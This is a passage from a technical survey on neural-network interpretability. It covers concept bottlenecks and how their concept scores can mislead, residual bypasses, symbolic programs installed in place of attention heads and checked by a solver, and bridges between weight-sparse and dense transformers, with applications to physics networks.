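For example, suppose that an activation has three numbers and the third is always the sum of the first two. The original head outputs a₁ − a₂. Take two arbitrary scores:

c₁ = 3a₁ + 4a₂ − a₃ and c₂ = −2a₁ − a₂ + 3a₃.

Since a₃ = a₁ + a₂, the scores simplify to c₁ = 2a₁ + 3a₂ and c₂ = a₁ + 2a₂. Solving for the activation gives a₁ = 2c₁ − 3c₂ and a₂ = −c₁ + 2c₂, so a head that computes 3c₁ − 5c₂ always has the same output as the original. For the activation (5, 2, 7), the scores are 16 and 9, and the new head outputs 48 − 45 = 3, the same as the original head's 5 − 2.

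Someone could label these scores "angle" and "energy", and the predictions would still be perfect. The scores do mediate the predictions, but those names would be wrong.

Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface than a flat one. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that random projections also preserve distances on smooth surfaces, so a flexible nonlinear head could approximately undo the projections. The number of projections needed grows in proportion to the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the number of units in the layer. This could be a particular problem for simple physical systems. Two numbers describe a frictionless pendulum's state, so the activations of a network that receives only this state can't vary in more than two independent ways, however wide its layers are. The head might then be able to approximately reconstruct the activations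 from a handful of meaningless scores.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested random scores on images by drawing random concept directions and training only the new head, a single linear layer. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of the network without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder rebuilt the original activations with less error. Bottlenecks with meaningful concept names did only slightly better than random ones of the same width. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence for named concepts unless it clearly exceeds that of a random bottleneck of the same width.

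### When the scores don't match their names

Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured the concepts directly on synthetic images of objects with known shapes, colours and textures. They trained π on several sources of concept examples and labels. They compared the trained head with a fixed rule that converts correct concepts into the correct class. Unlike the trained head, the fixed rule can't adapt to wrong scores.

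| Source of examples and labels | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, trained head | Class accuracy, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scenes in which all objects share the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Scenes in which at least one object has it | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different images | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Task images, 25% random label noise | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
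| Task images, labels from CLIP | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The trained head was almost perfect in every case, while the fixed rule sometimes scored little better than the roughly 0.03 expected from guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues used CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO to label images automatically. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a projection can probably reach a high concept accuracy, such as the 0.85 for Grounding DINO, by usually predicting absence.

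Shifted data explains the failure with visually different images. Abstract patterns taught the network a version of "striped" that didn't carry over to the task's objects. The concept accuracy was 0.98 on the patterns and similar training images but 0.77 on the task. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known bound for this problem:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept examples + D/2 + further terms.

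They estimate D by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If it misclassifies a fraction ε of images, D is about 2(1 − 2ε). D is therefore 0 when the datasets are indistinguishable (ε = 0.5) and 2 when the classifier separates them perfectly. At D = 2, the bound is uninformative because D/2 equals 1, the largest possible error. D is still useful for ranking datasets, and estimating it requires no concept labels for the task. Its correlation with the actual change in error was above 0.9 on the synthetic images and above 0.85 in a comparison of bird photographs with a general concept dataset.

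Systematic label errors are the other cause. A labelling model might report a boat whenever it sees water, and π would then learn to detect water. Random errors do much less harm. If π is a standard linear model trained to its optimum on the wrong labels, the slope of its error on the true labels is proportional to the average of

(wrong label − true label) × activation.

When the label errors are unrelated to the activations, this average is zero, and training finds the same π as with true labels. This is why 25% random noise left the concepts almost intact.

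Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore propose measuring the average size of the label errors and their correlation with each unit's activation. The correlation alone may be a poor guide. It was lowest for Grounding DINO (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), so they prefer that model on this criterion, but it did by far the worst with the fixed rule. Computing either measure also requires the true concept labels that automatic labelling is meant to replace.

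*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses a complementary test for built-in bottlenecks. The test keeps the trained head and replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones. If the head uses the concepts' meanings, its accuracy should not fall.

No published work seems to have installed a layer of named concepts in a frozen physics network. The closest case is the neutrino model PolarBERT with its summary replaced by a dictionary's reconstruction, but the variables in that bottleneck are learned features, and few of them have a clear physical meaning.

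Some of the tests would be easier in physics. A simulator can supply the true angle and energy for every state, so researchers wouldn't need a labelling model. A known law can also serve as the fixed rule. For a pendulum, researchers could insert the predicted angle q and momentum p into the correct rates of change, p and −sin q, instead of training a head that might compensate for wrong values. Shifted data would still be a problem if they trained π on simulations and then applied it to measurements.

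### A connection around the concepts

To recover lost accuracy, Yuksekgonul and colleagues added a second predictor r that receives the whole activation:

h(π(f(x))) + r(f(x)).

A residual connection, r, is trained last, with everything else fixed, to correct the remaining errors. It restored most of the lost accuracy in every reported comparison. But it bypasses the bottleneck, so two inputs with identical concept scores can get different predictions.

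The recovered accuracy also isn't evidence that the concepts are good. If all the parts are linear, r can use the matrix W − VP. The sum is then VPa + (W − VP)a = Wa, which is the original output whatever the concepts are.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that r changes the prediction only when the concept-based one is wrong, but acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. On CIFAR-100, r raised accuracy from 0.520 to 0.680, so it must have changed the predicted class for at least 16% of the images.

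Changing a concept score shifts the output by the same amount with or without r, because r doesn't depend on the concept scores. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that a residual connection slightly improved average performance but had no significant effect on how quickly predictions improved when the researchers corrected concepts. Fine-tuning the original network to respond to such corrections worked better, but it changes the network under study.

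Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on a bypass of this kind. They replace the extra information with a value that doesn't depend on the input and count how often the predicted class stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the bypass, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts determined the answer completely.

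One reason a model may rely on the bypass is that a simple head can't always combine the concepts correctly. For example, a weighted sum can't detect that exactly one of two concepts is present, so training may send that combination through the bypass. Debot and Marra reduced this reliance by penalising differences between the predictions with and without the extra information. In a model with a linear head, trained to classify whether a face was young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75% and moved most of the weight onto named concepts. They didn't run these experiments on Yuksekgonul and colleagues' models, although they class the variant with r as the same type.

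### Programs in place of attention heads

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, installed short symbolic programs in language models and checked the results with an automated solver. The solver takes a precise statement about a set of inputs and either proves it for all of them or returns a counterexample. The tasks were to close a string with the matching quotation mark, single or double, and to close a bracket with the matching type, square or curly.

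A solver's proof can cover different objects:

- **A circuit.** This is what remains of a network after researchers delete all but a few connections. In a model with about 8,000 parameters, the solver verified circuits with three connections for quotation marks and six for brackets, on 128 inputs each.
- **A surrogate of a circuit.** Here the solver compares a program with a small network fitted to the circuit's behaviour. The result carries over to the circuit only if that network matches it on every input in question. One program agreed with every example used to select it, but the solver found another input on which it chose the wrong quotation mark.
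- **A new model built around a program.** The program becomes part of the computation, and the proof describes the new model.

Attention heads are hard to check because products of learned vectors determine which earlier tokens they use. Somani replaced this calculation with a program that depends only on the tokens' identities and positions. Learned linear maps still determine what information the head takes from those tokens and what it outputs.

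After installing the programs, Somani fine-tuned the model to restore its performance. Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded in the small model, but the model then worked equally well with the programs disabled. The training loss depends only on the outputs, so if every parameter can change, strengthening another route lowers the loss just as well as using the programs. Somani next trained the model so that disabling a replaced head would harm it, but the computation moved to a later head. The small model came to depend on its programs only after Somani installed a program in that head too and made the training stricter.

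The same approach failed in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads. After fine-tuning, the model answered all 1,280 test prompts correctly, but removing the programs did not change its decisions. Somani then disabled the two relevant heads in the model as it was before any programs were installed, and it still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the prompts. Most of the bypass therefore already existed, and fine-tuning extended it to the other 24 prompts.

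Somani froze every parameter outside the program heads and trained only the maps through which those heads read and write. Disabling the heads removes everything that training changed, leaving exactly the model from before training. Training can therefore neither create a new bypass nor remove an existing one. The resulting model was correct on all 1,280 prompts with the program heads enabled, and on the same 1,256 with them disabled.

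The final circuit has three connections, which run from the token embeddings to the first MLP, then to one program head, and then to the output. For all 1,280 prompts, the solver proved that the circuit chooses correctly and that irrelevant content doesn't affect the choice. Each connection is necessary for 640 of the prompts. The solver also proved that changing each number in the circuit's final activation by up to 0.01 can't alter the choice. Somani notes that running the prompts would have been enough to check the choices, but not to cover this continuous range of changes.

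The proof covers only this circuit inside the rebuilt model, for the listed prompts and the choice between two tokens. Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. The program is also not a bottleneck in the full model, which can work without it on 98% of the prompts. Changes that made the model easier to check raised perplexity from about 23.0 to 24.67, and installing and training the programs then raised it to 25.57, a total increase of about 11%.

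The bracket task requires almost the same operation, but Somani found no small circuit for it in the larger model. Two attempts produced circuits that were correct on all the prompts used to select them, but on only 247 and 255 of 256 new ones. A third was correct on all 512 new prompts, but it used 340 connections and all 144 attention heads. Similar tasks can therefore be spread through a network in different ways. Somani didn't install a program for brackets in the larger model.

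In the closest physics example, Tan and colleagues inserted formulas into a Lorenz network and then trained the surrounding layers further. Those layers couldn't bypass the formulas because the network already had a built-in bottleneck there. In a physics model without one, a researcher would have to disable the installed formula and check that the predictions fail. A solver would also have to cover a continuous range of physical states instead of a list of prompts.

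### Bridges from a sparse model to an existing one

Another approach is to train a second, more readable network and link it to the original. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

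They compared circuits from a sparse model and an ordinary dense one with similar overall performance. To extract a circuit, they fixed as many units as possible at their average values while keeping the model accurate on one task. Across 20 simple tasks, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Its circuit for closing a quotation had nine connections. The outline of that circuit resembled Somani's, with an early MLP that identifies the quotation mark and a later attention head that copies its type.

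Another circuit counted nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and cause errors. The complete sparse model made these errors, and so did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence for the circuit than its accuracy on its own task, because the prediction was new and was tested on the complete network.

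Small circuits can still be misleading. A 2026 replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but that extraction can produce mechanisms the full model doesn't use. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Extraction found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

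In another test, the correct pronoun depended on the first of two names. The examples used for extraction always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and producing the opposite pronoun. On new examples with two men or two women, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many extracted circuits gave it almost none, evidently because they relied on the second name.

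The replication removed units by setting them to zero instead of to their average values, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. It concludes that the extraction method is flawed, not sparse training. An extracted circuit is itself a surrogate, since removing the other units can change what the remaining ones do.

Gao and colleagues connected a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with bridges, which are simple maps that translate between the two models' activations before each attention or MLP module. Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards matching the dense model's predictions in mixed runs, where one model does the first part of the computation and the other finishes it. Each mixed run switches models only once, so these runs cover only a few of the 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign a four-layer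 model's eight modules to the two models.

In practice, the bridges are approximate. Gao and colleagues compare each one to a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so a bridge, like an autoencoder, can leave a reconstruction error. If the bridges were exact, the sparse model would be an exact abstraction of the dense one, as Beckers and colleagues define the term.

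They tested the bridges by steering a four-layer dense model. In the first test, they found a unit in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They translated the difference in its activation between the two cases through the bridge and added the result to the dense model's activations. For a string that began with a double quotation mark, the probability of a single closing mark rose steeply. In the second test, they used a unit that signals whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to output a colon after "return True", where a new line was correct, but the effect was weaker.

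These interventions show that the dense model responds to directions found in the sparse one, but not that it computes those quantities by the same steps. Gao and colleagues describe the results as preliminary. The sparse wiring was found only in the sparse model, so any claim about the dense model depends on how well the bridges translate between the two.

Bridging leaves the dense model's accuracy unchanged. A sparse model used in its place would need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run at comparable ability. Many weights in sparse models also remain unexplained. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* used a language model to write short accounts of when individual weights matter, then tested these accounts on new data. It counted 17–35% of the nonzero weights in sparse models as interpretable, compared with 5–9% in dense ones.

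No one seems to have built a bridged sparse model for a network trained on physics. The extra computation would be less of an obstacle for a small network. Even a thousandfold increase would be practical for the plain pendulum network, which has fewer than 9,000 parameters, but probably not for Walrus, which has 1.3 billion.
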